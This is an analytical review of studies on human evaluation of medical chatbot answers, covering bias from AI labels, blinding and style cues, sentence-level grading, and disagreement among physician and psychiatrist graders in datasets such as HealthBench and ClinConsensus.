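*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) gave each of 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions each physician received were accurate and two were wrong, and human experts had written them all. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI system, and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist. All the physicians rated the quality of the advice and then made their own diagnosis.

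The 138 radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when they thought a colleague had given it. That difference was about half as large as the 1.00-point drop in their ratings when the diagnosis was wrong. The other 127 physicians worked in internal or emergency medicine and had less training in reading X-rays. Their gap was 0.22 points, which chance could explain.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the specialists were averse to AI advice, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The two gaps differ by 0.31 with a standard error of about 0.22, so chance could also explain the difference between the groups. The radiologists rated the AI's advice lower but relied on it about as much as on a colleague's, and the label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either group's own diagnoses.

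The result did not fully repeat in a later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where the label barely affected the ratings. The researchers suggest that the difference arose because physicians in the earlier experiment had seen some wrong advice, and people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a human's. If they are right, ordinary chatbot evaluations are more like the earlier experiment, because graders usually see some bad answers.

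Two other studies are closer to grading chatbot answers, but neither assigned the label at random. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 150 health questions from doctors on an online platform and from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Three physicians who knew the source scored the AI's answers well below the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who graded blind showed no significant preference on any of these measures.

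Severity alone can't explain this, because both panels graded both kinds of answer. An interaction between grader and type of answer could, since one or two people who particularly dislike GPT-3's manner are enough to shift the result of a panel of three. The order of grading may also have mattered, because the informed physicians had finished grading the AI's answers before anyone asked them to grade the doctors'.

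*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of different panels by using the same five physicians in an open round and a blind round. In the open round, the physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to three AI tools and rated the results. In the blind round, researchers put 25 new dilemmas to the same tools, added one human-written answer per dilemma, and gave all the answers a similar format. The median rating of the AI answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both rounds (p = 0.90).

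The rounds differed in more than the label, which weakens this result as evidence for unblinded grading. In the open round, the physicians could ask up to ten follow-up questions and stop when they were satisfied. A doctor who has steered a chatbot to a useful reply may well rate it generously, and this could offset a penalty for knowing that an AI wrote it. The researchers also calculated that the study could detect only gaps of at least roughly 0.26 to 0.52 points, depending on how widely the ratings varied, so it would have missed a smaller bias.

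### When lay readers see it

The randomised evidence from the public is much firmer. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, from AI, or from a human working with AI. They rated advice labelled "AI" as less reliable and less empathic than advice labelled "human", by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation on each measure. Advice labelled as coming from a human working with AI was rated no better than advice labelled "AI". The label did not affect ratings of how comprehensible the advice was, perhaps because readers can judge that without trusting the author.

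Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both the true author and the stated one. Each of 1,454 people read one question from an online medical forum with one answer, by either ChatGPT or a physician. These are the average empathy ratings on a 5-point scale:

| | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
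| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The stated author changed scores by 0.25 to 0.35 points, and the actual text changed them by about a full point. Ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern. On these answers, the stated author's effect was too small to have reversed the comparison.

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed several checks, one of which was to name the stated author correctly. This left 978 people in the groups told "physician" and 476 in the groups told "chatbot". If the author check removed more people from the chatbot groups, perhaps because they had not believed or noticed the label, the remaining groups were no longer random.

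Other experiments suggest that the label is one influence among several. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice fitted common sense mattered at least as much. They found accurate advice less credible when it sounded wrong, especially when the stakes were high. Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled the answers they showed to 100 lay readers. The labels made little difference overall, but readers trusted accurate AI answers more when these were labelled as a doctor's.

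The penalty for AI isn't universal either. In *Human analysts or artificial intelligence?*, readers of an athlete's performance report found it more credible when they thought an AI had produced it, but also thought it took less account of the athlete as an individual. A review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, until they learned which was which. Because the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the criterion and the subject, researchers can't correct unblinded grades by adding a fixed number of points to everything an AI wrote.

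### When graders guess the author

Some studies hide the author, ask graders to guess who it was, and find large gaps when they compare scores by guess. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues had 43 psychologists and psychotherapists rate answers to letters from a Swedish newspaper's advice column. Some answers were written by the newspaper's experts and the rest by GPT-4. For emotional empathy, the clinicians gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to answers they believed an expert had written and 2.42 to answers they believed AI had written. They identified the author correctly only 45% of the time.

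Nobody randomly assigned the psychologists' beliefs about who wrote each answer, so the 1.7-point gap may not be entirely the bias toward expert advice that Franke Föyen and colleagues call it. A psychologist who finds an answer warm and wise may conclude that a human wrote it. When Ruben and colleagues assigned the stated author themselves, the gap in empathy ratings was about a fifth as large. Their readers were not clinicians, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the 1.7-point gap arose because psychologists guessed the author from how much they liked the answer.

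*When ELIZA meets therapists* has the same ambiguity. Participants gave their highest ratings to ChatGPT responses they thought a therapist had written, and their lowest to therapist responses they thought ChatGPT had written. Prejudice against ChatGPT would produce this pattern, but so would participants assuming that any response they liked came from a therapist.

### When graders know which model they are grading

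Even if every answer comes from an AI, graders may expect more of one model than of another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) measured how such expectations affected 162 lay users. Each user worked with one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write an outreach message and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, they saw a page introducing the model, but two thirds of them saw a false one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, or the reverse.

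Before using a model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if its description oversold it and 4.79 if the description undersold it. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. Frequent chatbot users were no less susceptible to the descriptions. The quality of users' work depended on the actual model, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues also claim that ratings reflect expectations more than performance. They found that the quality of a user's work did not predict how the user's opinion of the model changed, while a question about whether the model had met expectations did. But the comparison favors expectations. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' at only 0.30, about as weakly as the raters' scores correlated with one another. Such a noisy measure would predict little even if quality mattered a great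 deal. Saying that the model met expectations, meanwhile, is close to stating the opinion it is supposed to predict. The random assignment supports a narrower but still worrying conclusion: a false description shifts ratings, and some hands-on use doesn't fully undo it.

Expert evaluations are often open to this bias. In *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues (2026) asked six spine surgeons to grade two versions of ChatGPT on ten common questions about scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine). The surgeons knew which version had written each answer. The researchers found no significant difference between the versions, and they warn that expectations may have biased the ratings in either direction. A surgeon might be generous to the newer model because it is supposed to be better, or hold it to a higher standard for the same reason.

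The design gives no way to find out. Write *q* for the real difference in quality between the versions and *e* for the effect of knowing their names. The surgeons' labels yield one number:

gap under true names = *q* + *e*

A gap near zero could mean that both terms are near zero, or that the newer version really is better and the surgeons were harder on it. More surgeons or more questions would make the sum more precise without separating its parts. A second panel that sees the same answers with the names swapped would supply the missing equation:

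gap under swapped names = *q* − *e*

If the newer version's answers scored 0.5 points higher under true names and 0.1 higher under swapped ones, the real difference, *q*, would be 0.3 and the effect of the names would be 0.2. A panel that sees no names estimates *q* directly, without anyone having to deceive the graders. In the scoliosis study, expectations were one obstacle and low agreement between graders was another. The intraclass correlation was 0.04, so hardly any of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers.

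### What blinding hides and what style gives away

Blinding is the usual remedy, and it works well on cues outside the answer's text. In *ChatGPT’s and Claude’s responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, three surgeons graded booklets with a uniform typeface and no model names. Researchers can also delete sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", but they can't disguise the length, vocabulary or tone without changing the answer itself.

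Graders can recognise a chatbot's answer even when it is unlabelled. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* removed revealing sentences and shuffled the answers, yet one of its three evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answer in 69 of 70 cases and the other two did so in all 70. The median length was 186 words for ChatGPT's answers and 77 for the physicians'. The evaluators also saw the two answers side by side, so they only had to decide which looked more like a chatbot's.

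The graders preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. The study can't show how much of that preference came from recognising the author, but probably not all of it did. ChatGPT 3.5, an old version, described the insulin Actrapid as a painkiller. An error like that deserves a low grade, and it also reveals that a chatbot wrote the answer.

Structure and tone are clues, as well as length. Ruben and colleagues had eleven research assistants code the forum answers without knowing who wrote them or that AI was involved. The assistants found ChatGPT's answers more structured, more reassuring and more collaborative. The largest difference was that the physicians' answers sounded rushed.

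In two other studies, graders did no better than chance at guessing whether a chatbot or a person had written an answer. Franke Föyen and colleagues told GPT-4 to write like a professional psychologist with a newspaper column, and they removed bullet points from its answers. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers were right about half the time, and answers from both sources averaged 40 to 47 words.

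The style that makes text recognizable as AI-written is largely a default that a good prompt can remove. The best evidence comes from *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), in which 100 clinicians read descriptions of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, all written by language models. The clinicians attributed 77.8% of the descriptions to AI when the model received only a bare request, but 14.7% when the prompt included a full psychological account of the case. For two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure with the full prompt was zero.

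Whether to remove the chatbot's style from its answers depends on what the evaluation is for. Rewriting the answers in a doctor's style makes for a fairer test of whether a model's medical knowledge matches a doctor's. But if the evaluation is meant to measure how good the chatbot is for patients, the graders should see what patients will see, including the headings.

Another approach is to avoid mentioning AI to the evaluators. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, they compared "Answer A" with "Answer B" without being told that one came from a chatbot. They may have suspected it, but they had less reason to look for signs of it.

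Researchers who blind their graders should also ask them to guess the source of each answer after grading, and publish the results. If the guesses are no better than chance, graders credited human and AI answers to humans about equally often, so any prejudice about the source affects both about equally and mostly cancels in the comparison. If the guesses are better than chance, the study can't rule out bias, but this doesn't prove bias either, since graders may have recognised the AI by its mistakes.

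### Whole answers or single sentences

Length and presentation can sway graders even when they don't know who wrote an answer. Bologna and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from physician graders, although they designed their study to compare two grading formats and did not deliberately vary length or style.

The experiment used 100 real questions from users of a health app. Each question had one answer written by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by the open-weight model Llama 3.1. These averaged 106, 124 and 170 tokens respectively (a token is a word or part of a word). Six physicians graded the answers in two groups of three, with each group grading all the answers to half the questions. In one format, a physician rated the whole answer. In the other, the physician saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated only that sentence, for up to six randomly chosen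 sentences per answer.

Each physician graded the same answers in both formats, in alternating blocks, so a difference between the formats can't be due to different graders. Each table cell gives the result for whole answers, then the result by sentence. Scores run from 0 to 1. Agreement is Randolph's kappa, shown as a range where two ways of combining the sentence labels gave different values.

| | Physicians' answers | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | Agreement |
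|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.74 → 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.94 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.27–0.43 |

The physicians' answers went from clearly last to first for correctness. Bologna and colleagues suggest a bias toward the length and style of the models' answers, but differences in how the two formats turn labels into scores could also explain the change.

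When they combined sentence labels into a verdict on the answer, a single incorrect sentence was enough to fail it for correctness. If 2% of sentences were wrong, about 11% of six-sentence answers would fail. This strict rule should have lowered the sentence-based scores, so it can't explain why the physicians' answers rose from 0.78 to 0.99. Neutral labels might have contributed, because a neutral verdict on a whole answer falls short of full marks, while a neutral sentence doesn't count as incorrect and may not have lowered the score.

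Omission is a more serious rival explanation. When asked what causes ringworm, the physician wrote four sentences on the fungus, the rash, how it spreads and how to treat it. Llama's answer added the names of the fungi, a list of risk factors and the time until symptoms appear. Someone grading the whole answer can notice that the physician left these out. Grading by sentence doesn't penalize omissions, so the physician's answer can get full marks if all four sentences are true. The invented warfarin answer that never mentioned the warning signs of a bleed would also get full marks this way.

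Marking a short answer down for what it leaves out is partly a bias under the study's rubric. The rubric defines correctness in terms of scientific evidence, appropriate certainty and logical consistency, and puts addressing all of the patient's concerns under relevance. A physician who lowered the correctness score because an answer was thin let one criterion affect the score for another, which is a halo effect. But the short answers may in fact have been thin, in which case the 0.99 excludes a real weakness as well as any prejudice against them.

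The other two criteria don't settle the question. If grading by sentence simply removed a bias against short answers, the physicians' answers should have caught up on relevance too. They stayed last, though their gap with the models shrank from 0.21–0.24 to 0.10–0.15. All three relevance scores fell, even though the scoring rule was lenient and one relevant sentence was enough. Perhaps background sentences look irrelevant when graders judge them individually.

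One sentence was also enough for risks, and there the rule could account for the physicians' entire gain. Under the rubric, an answer should describe all potential consequences in detail. Few short answers do this, but many contain a single sentence about a risk.

Length bias therefore remains plausible but unproven. Researchers could test for it with the existing labels by checking whether, among the physicians' answers, the longer ones scored higher for correctness when graded whole. A proper experiment would take one answer, add some true but uninformative sentences to a copy, and give each version to a random half of the graders. If the padded copy scored higher for correctness, neither omission nor the scoring rule could explain the difference.

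### Agreement, time and fewer sentences

Bologna and colleagues recommend grading correctness by sentence and relevance by whole answer, because the physicians agreed most that way. But agreement on correctness may have been higher by sentence simply because almost every answer passed. The pass rate was about 97%, if the published scores are the shares that passed. Two physicians who each passed 97% of answers at random would agree on 94% of them. Their Randolph's kappa, which doesn't adjust for lopsided labels, would be 0.87. The real physicians' kappa was about 0.88.

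Each physician regraded six answers at the end of the study, and their consistency didn't favour grading by sentence either. For correctness, they repeated their earlier verdict 97% of the time when grading whole answers and 86% when grading by sentence. For relevance, the figures were 86% and 64%. They were more consistent by sentence only for risks, at 67% against 47%. These figures come from too few answers to support a firm conclusion.

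Graders had low agreement on risk disclosure in both formats. Bologna and colleagues think the task itself is the problem, since a grader has to work out what the answer should have said. They suggest trying a checklist of risks.

The physicians also took longer to grade by sentence, averaging 459.8 seconds per answer compared with 239.3 seconds when they graded whole answers. They found the sentence format harder and more mentally demanding, but less frustrating, and they were no more confident in their labels.

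To test whether graders could label fewer sentences, Bologna and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the sentence labels and compared the resulting ratings with those from all six sentences. With three sentences, the correlation was above 0.8. Graders varied less on correctness and risks than they did when rating whole answers, and slightly more on relevance. The researchers conclude that labeling three sentences works nearly as well as labeling six and takes about as long as rating a whole answer.

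The correlation overstates how well grading three sentences substitutes for grading all six, because the three are included in the six. Even if sentence scores were pure noise, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of all six. The time saving is an estimate, since nobody graded only three sentences from the start, and a physician still has to read the whole answer to judge a sentence in context.

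Checking three sentences per answer may well be enough to compare the average quality of two chatbots, but it is less reliable for safety. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer is dangerous, a random sample of three will leave it out half the time, and the answer will pass.

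## What expert ratings and interviews show about disagreement

Most expert evaluations include no experiment, such as swapping the author's name or padding an answer, so researchers have only the labels. If several people graded the same answers, researchers can still learn a good deal from the labels about why graders disagree. In one study, the researchers also interviewed the graders afterwards.

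### Where the variation lies in HealthBench

HealthBench, the OpenAI dataset with met/not-met labels, has the largest such collection. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and that the model GPT-4.1 does the routine grading. To check that grader, physicians labeled 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 of the criteria. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of labels and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

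To find where the variation in these labels comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a version of the rating equation in which each label (1 for met, 0 for not met) depends on the physician's severity, the criterion and a residual. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, criteria for 15.8% and the residual for 81.8%.

The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician marks a criterion as met, so two physicians picked at random would differ by about 7 points on average. These differences average out across 186 people, but they could easily determine which chatbot scores highest if a different physician graded each one.

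The 81.8% residual can include more than disagreement or inconsistency, although Borgohain and Mariathas equate it with pattern noise plus occasion noise. Their model has no term for the case, so differences between answers can end up in the residual even when physicians agree about them. Suppose every physician agrees that one answer names the warning signs of a bleed and another doesn't. The first answer is labeled 1 and the second 0, and neither the physician term nor the criterion term can account for that difference.

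The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much variance within cases remains after subtracting the physicians' share. Two yes-or-no labels of the same case differ by either 0 or 1, so their average squared difference equals the share of pairs that disagree, which Borgohain and Mariathas put at 0.220. That average is also twice the variance within cases, so the variance within cases is 0.110. Subtracting the physicians' 0.004 leaves 0.106, or 59% of the total variance of 0.181.

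| Source of variation | Published share | Share with cases separated |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's severity | 2.4% | 2% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Differences between cases that physicians agree on | in the residual | 23% |
| Disagreement on particular cases, and random error | in the residual | 59% |

Using the raw rate of 22.5% instead of 0.220 changes the last two figures by little more than a point. More than a quarter of the residual is therefore agreement. This weakens the main finding but doesn't overturn it, since disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest part.

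Borgohain and Mariathas describe the intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians on another medical benchmark as "substantially higher" than their own 2.4%, but the two numbers measure nearly opposite things. The 0.43 is the share of variation on which clinicians agree, while the 2.4% is a share that comes from the clinicians themselves. The comparable HealthBench figure is the sum of the middle two rows, about 0.39.

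Little of the recorded information predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. Disagreement rates did not differ reliably between any two of 26 medical specialties. Physicians who seemed to be grading within their own specialty agreed no more often, though the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had labelled. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A statistical model using answer length and the criterion's wording identified the contested cases only slightly better than chance.

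Some of the 59% must be individual physicians' inconsistency, but nobody knows how much, because no physician labelled the same case twice. It could be a lot, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Their claim that the limit on agreement is "largely structural" is therefore premature. If half the disagreement came from tired or hurried physicians, a second look would remove that half.

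### Missing context and true uncertainty

The kind of uncertainty in a prompt did make a difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench prompts into three groups. In the first, the user had left out something a doctor would want to know or had phrased the question ambiguously. In the second, the user had given the necessary facts, but medicine has no settled answer. The third contained no real uncertainty.

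Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was unsettled medical knowledge. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or ambiguous, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty. For unsettled medical knowledge, the odds ratio was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

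If the evidence on a treatment is mixed, two competent physicians can agree that a good answer should make that clear. But if a patient asks about ibuprofen without mentioning their age, kidneys or other medicines, each physician has to imagine the missing details, and they may imagine different ones.

Borgohain and Mariathas call the finding actionable because whoever writes the test questions can add the missing details. Doing so may help less than the odds ratio suggests.

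The uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison is also observational. Answers to prompts with missing details are likely to be graded on whether they ask for those details, and physicians disagreed on criteria about seeking context more often (30.0%) than on any other group of criteria. The disagreement may therefore come from the criteria rather than the gaps in the prompts. A proper test would add the missing facts to a random half of the prompts and keep the criteria the same.

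### Two cohorts of physicians in ClinConsensus

ClinConsensus is a Chinese benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. To see how well its labels reproduce, Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians grade the same answers by 11 models to 250 cases, which gives 82,500 pairs of labels. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in training). The second had 45, all more senior.

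The junior group marked 51.0% of criteria as met and the senior group 54.3%, so seniority had little effect on overall strictness. These group percentages don't show how much individuals vary, though, because strict and lenient members offset each other within each group.

The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1. They took one group's labels as the reference, scored how well the other group reproduced the "met" and "not met" labels separately, and averaged the two scores. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and random labelling gives about 0.5 when both groups mark a similar share of criteria as "met". The values ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model that wrote the answers, with a mean of 0.772. Because about half the labels were "met", this mean corresponds to agreement on roughly 77% of criteria and a kappa of about 0.54. Physicians in HealthBench agreed on a similar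 share of cases, but more of that agreement would be expected by chance because 77% of the labels were "met".

Physicians agreed most on answers by DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast and least on those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low agreement to answers that are broadly right but leave things implicit. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and high blood pressure. Claude's answer covered the right conditions and warning signs, but physicians differed over whether its general advice met criteria that called for specific emergency thresholds or a warning not to adjust medicines alone. Macro-F1 for that answer was 0.253, far below chance. The most likely explanation is that the two physicians made opposite decisions about whether implied advice was enough, so one passed most of the criteria and the other failed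 most of them.

Differences in who graded each model could also explain the ranking. In the senior group, 21 to 31 physicians graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, and 4 to 12 graded each of the other seven. When only a few physicians grade a model, one who is unusually strict can lower agreement for that model alone. It is impossible to tell from this design whether Claude's answers were harder to grade or just had different graders.

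### Three psychiatrists, eight criteria

Jafari and colleagues collected far fewer labels but learned more about the people who gave them. They wrote prompts as users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and varied how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models answered 90 prompts each. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session with practice answers, then each graded all 360 answers alone without knowing which model had written them.

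The table gives each psychiatrist's average on a 5-point scale and the intraclass correlation for a single grader.

| Criterion | A | B | C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
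| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Every figure in the last column counts as poor on any of the usual scales. Part of the reason may be that the answers were similar in quality. An intraclass correlation measures the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers, so it falls when the answers barely differ, even if the graders disagree no more than before. Harm scores averaged between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, which left little room for the answers to differ.

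It would take about eleven such psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.8, according to the Spearman–Brown formula applied to the pooled figure of 0.269. The number varies widely, with ten needed for active listening and 42 for boundaries.

Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the answers (332 of 360) a 2 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues add that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but that is close to C's overall rate, so A's score made almost no difference to C's. They also interpret the negative Krippendorff's alpha for this criterion as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. However, a constant gap between graders is enough to produce a negative alpha. If one grader gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither grader's scores vary. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive,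 so the psychiatrists' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together.

A constant gap like this cancels out when the same three people compare four chatbots. The bigger problem is that nearly all of C's labels are identical, so they barely help distinguish the chatbots.

### Disagreement on the most dangerous topics

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could be fatal. They measured disagreement with the mean absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from the panel's average. It was 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. It was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461.

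According to the abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the study's table shows slightly more disagreement about hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD, the category with the least disagreement, is 0.137 points, with a confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Each category contains only 36 answers, and comparing a category near the top with the one at the bottom makes the difference look more certain than it would if the researchers had chosen the pair in advance. The psychiatrists disagreed about every category, and somewhat more about suicide and psychosis. This pattern is plausible, and worrying if true, but modest.

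Disagreement also depended on the chatbot. For boundaries, the deviation was highest on GPT-5's answers, at 0.921 points. Agreement measured on one chatbot's answers may therefore not hold for another's, even with the same graders and rubric.

### What the interviews add

After grading, each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and tended to pass it if not. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure because the person might close the chat and never try again. C stressed culture and circumstance. Since a chatbot can't account for how isolated its user is or whom they could turn to, C wanted it to state its limits explicitly.

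Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects three coherent clinical outlooks rather than measurement error. The interviews support part of this conclusion. A's and C's accounts of boundaries closely match their scores, and a slip of attention is unlikely to produce the same score 332 times.

Jafari and colleagues describe their harm scales inconsistently, which casts doubt on their account of C. In the main text, they state that higher harm scores mean more harm, and they therefore describe C as consistently severe, finding the answers both the most harmful and the least adequate as therapy. In their appendix, however, higher scores mean less harm. A 1 for severity means that death or irreversible harm is likely and a 5 means no foreseeable harm, while a 5 for likelihood means that the answer contains no harmful content or actively discourages it. In the methods section,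 too, 5 is always the best score.

If the appendix is right, C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C considered the answers safer than A or B did. The appendix is probably right, because the psychiatrists saw these descriptions next to every answer as they graded. In that case, C was the strictest grader on empathy and boundaries and the most lenient on harm. B, whose stated priority was engagement, was the strictest on harm, and A, the safety-first psychiatrist, was in between.

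The outlooks may still be real. A psychiatrist can find an answer harmless and still think it should have said it came from an AI. But the outlooks don't neatly match the scores, and one severity number per grader can't describe this panel. The interviews also have limits. Each outlook belongs to one person, so nobody can separate the outlook from the individual, and people asked to explain their scores afterward will often find a principle that fits. Repeat labels would have helped, since a psychiatrist with a real outlook should give an answer the same score twice, but each psychiatrist graded each answer only once.

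The rubric may also have caused some of the conflict over boundaries. Its description of a 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when warranted. An answer that doesn't disclose that the chatbot is an AI, doesn't overstep, and refers the user to a therapist fits the first half of the 2 and the second half of the 4. C scored the disclaimer and A scored the referral. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral might have produced near-perfect agreement on what the answer contained. The psychiatrists would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that disagreement would be separate and explicit.

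The psychiatrists also complained that they had to judge a single reply, when what matters in mental health takes months to emerge, and that they knew nothing about the user. B said a colleague "might imagine a different person than you do," which is the same missing-context problem as in HealthBench.

### Why severity is small in one dataset and large in another

HealthBench suggests that differences in graders' severity hardly matter, while the psychiatrists' average ratings for boundaries are 1.7 points apart. The two studies differ in format, number of graders and subject, so this contrast can't be attributed to any one of these.

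The subject matter alone can't explain the disagreement, because other mental health panels have agreed well. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to users with psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. After trying them on practice examples, they rewrote the criteria that caused disagreement. Two graders then labelled 64 replies on all seven criteria and reached a kappa of 0.80.

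In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians grade simulated conversations about suicide risk, three to a conversation, using a form with 30 specific items. The clinicians reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, and all three agreed on 74.7% of the final ratings. Agreement may have been higher because the clinicians all worked for the same company and because the form automatically marked four of its five dimensions as "not relevant" when a conversation contained no sign of risk.

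In other medical work, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians judge only whether answers were correct, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.612. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.748 to 0.940 for the average of five experts' ratings. Converting these with the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert, still well above the psychiatrists' agreement.

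| Study | Graders | What they judged | Agreement for single graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | 2 | seven yes/no criteria on psychosis | kappa 0.80 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 | 30-item form on suicide risk | alpha 0.77 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 10 | correctness | kappa 0.61 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 135 | 30 yes/no criteria per case | kappa about 0.54 |
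| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 | one yes/no criterion per case | about 0.39 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | eight 5-point scales | ICC 0.27 |

The statistics aren't strictly comparable, but their order suggests that question format matters a great deal. A grader's strictness can affect the answer to "How empathic is this, from 1 to 5?" much more than the answer to "Does the reply suggest professional help?", because each grader has to decide what a 4 looks like.

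Adding graders doesn't shrink the typical gap between two of them, but a panel of three gives a poor estimate of that gap because one unusual member can dominate it. HealthBench may well contain physicians as demanding as C, whose labels have little effect among those of 185 others. Its single-grader figure of 0.39 is also not far above the psychiatrists' 0.27. The physicians disagreed often, but over particular cases and not because some were strict throughout.

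Narrow criteria move the disagreement from the graders to whoever writes the rubric. Reese and colleagues count any actionable advice to a user with psychosis as a mark against the reply, on the grounds that nobody has shown such advice to be safe. Jafari and colleagues' rubric gives its top score for actionability to a tailored, step-by-step plan. Two panels could each apply their own rubric with perfect agreement and still reach opposite conclusions about the same reply. In Bentley and colleagues' rubric, failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI is "suboptimal" but unlikely to do harm. Whoever wrote that rule settled the dispute between A and C before grading started.

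### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Jafari and colleagues argue that researchers should stop averaging such labels. If psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric describes as a partial disclaimer with mildly over-directive advice. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the answer, so a model trained on the average would learn a standard that neither holds.

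They don't expect adjudication to solve the problem. Longer discussion might produce conformity instead of insight, one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position, and there may be no correct answer to find. They prefer asking graders to declare their outlook in advance, reporting scores separately for each outlook, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review.

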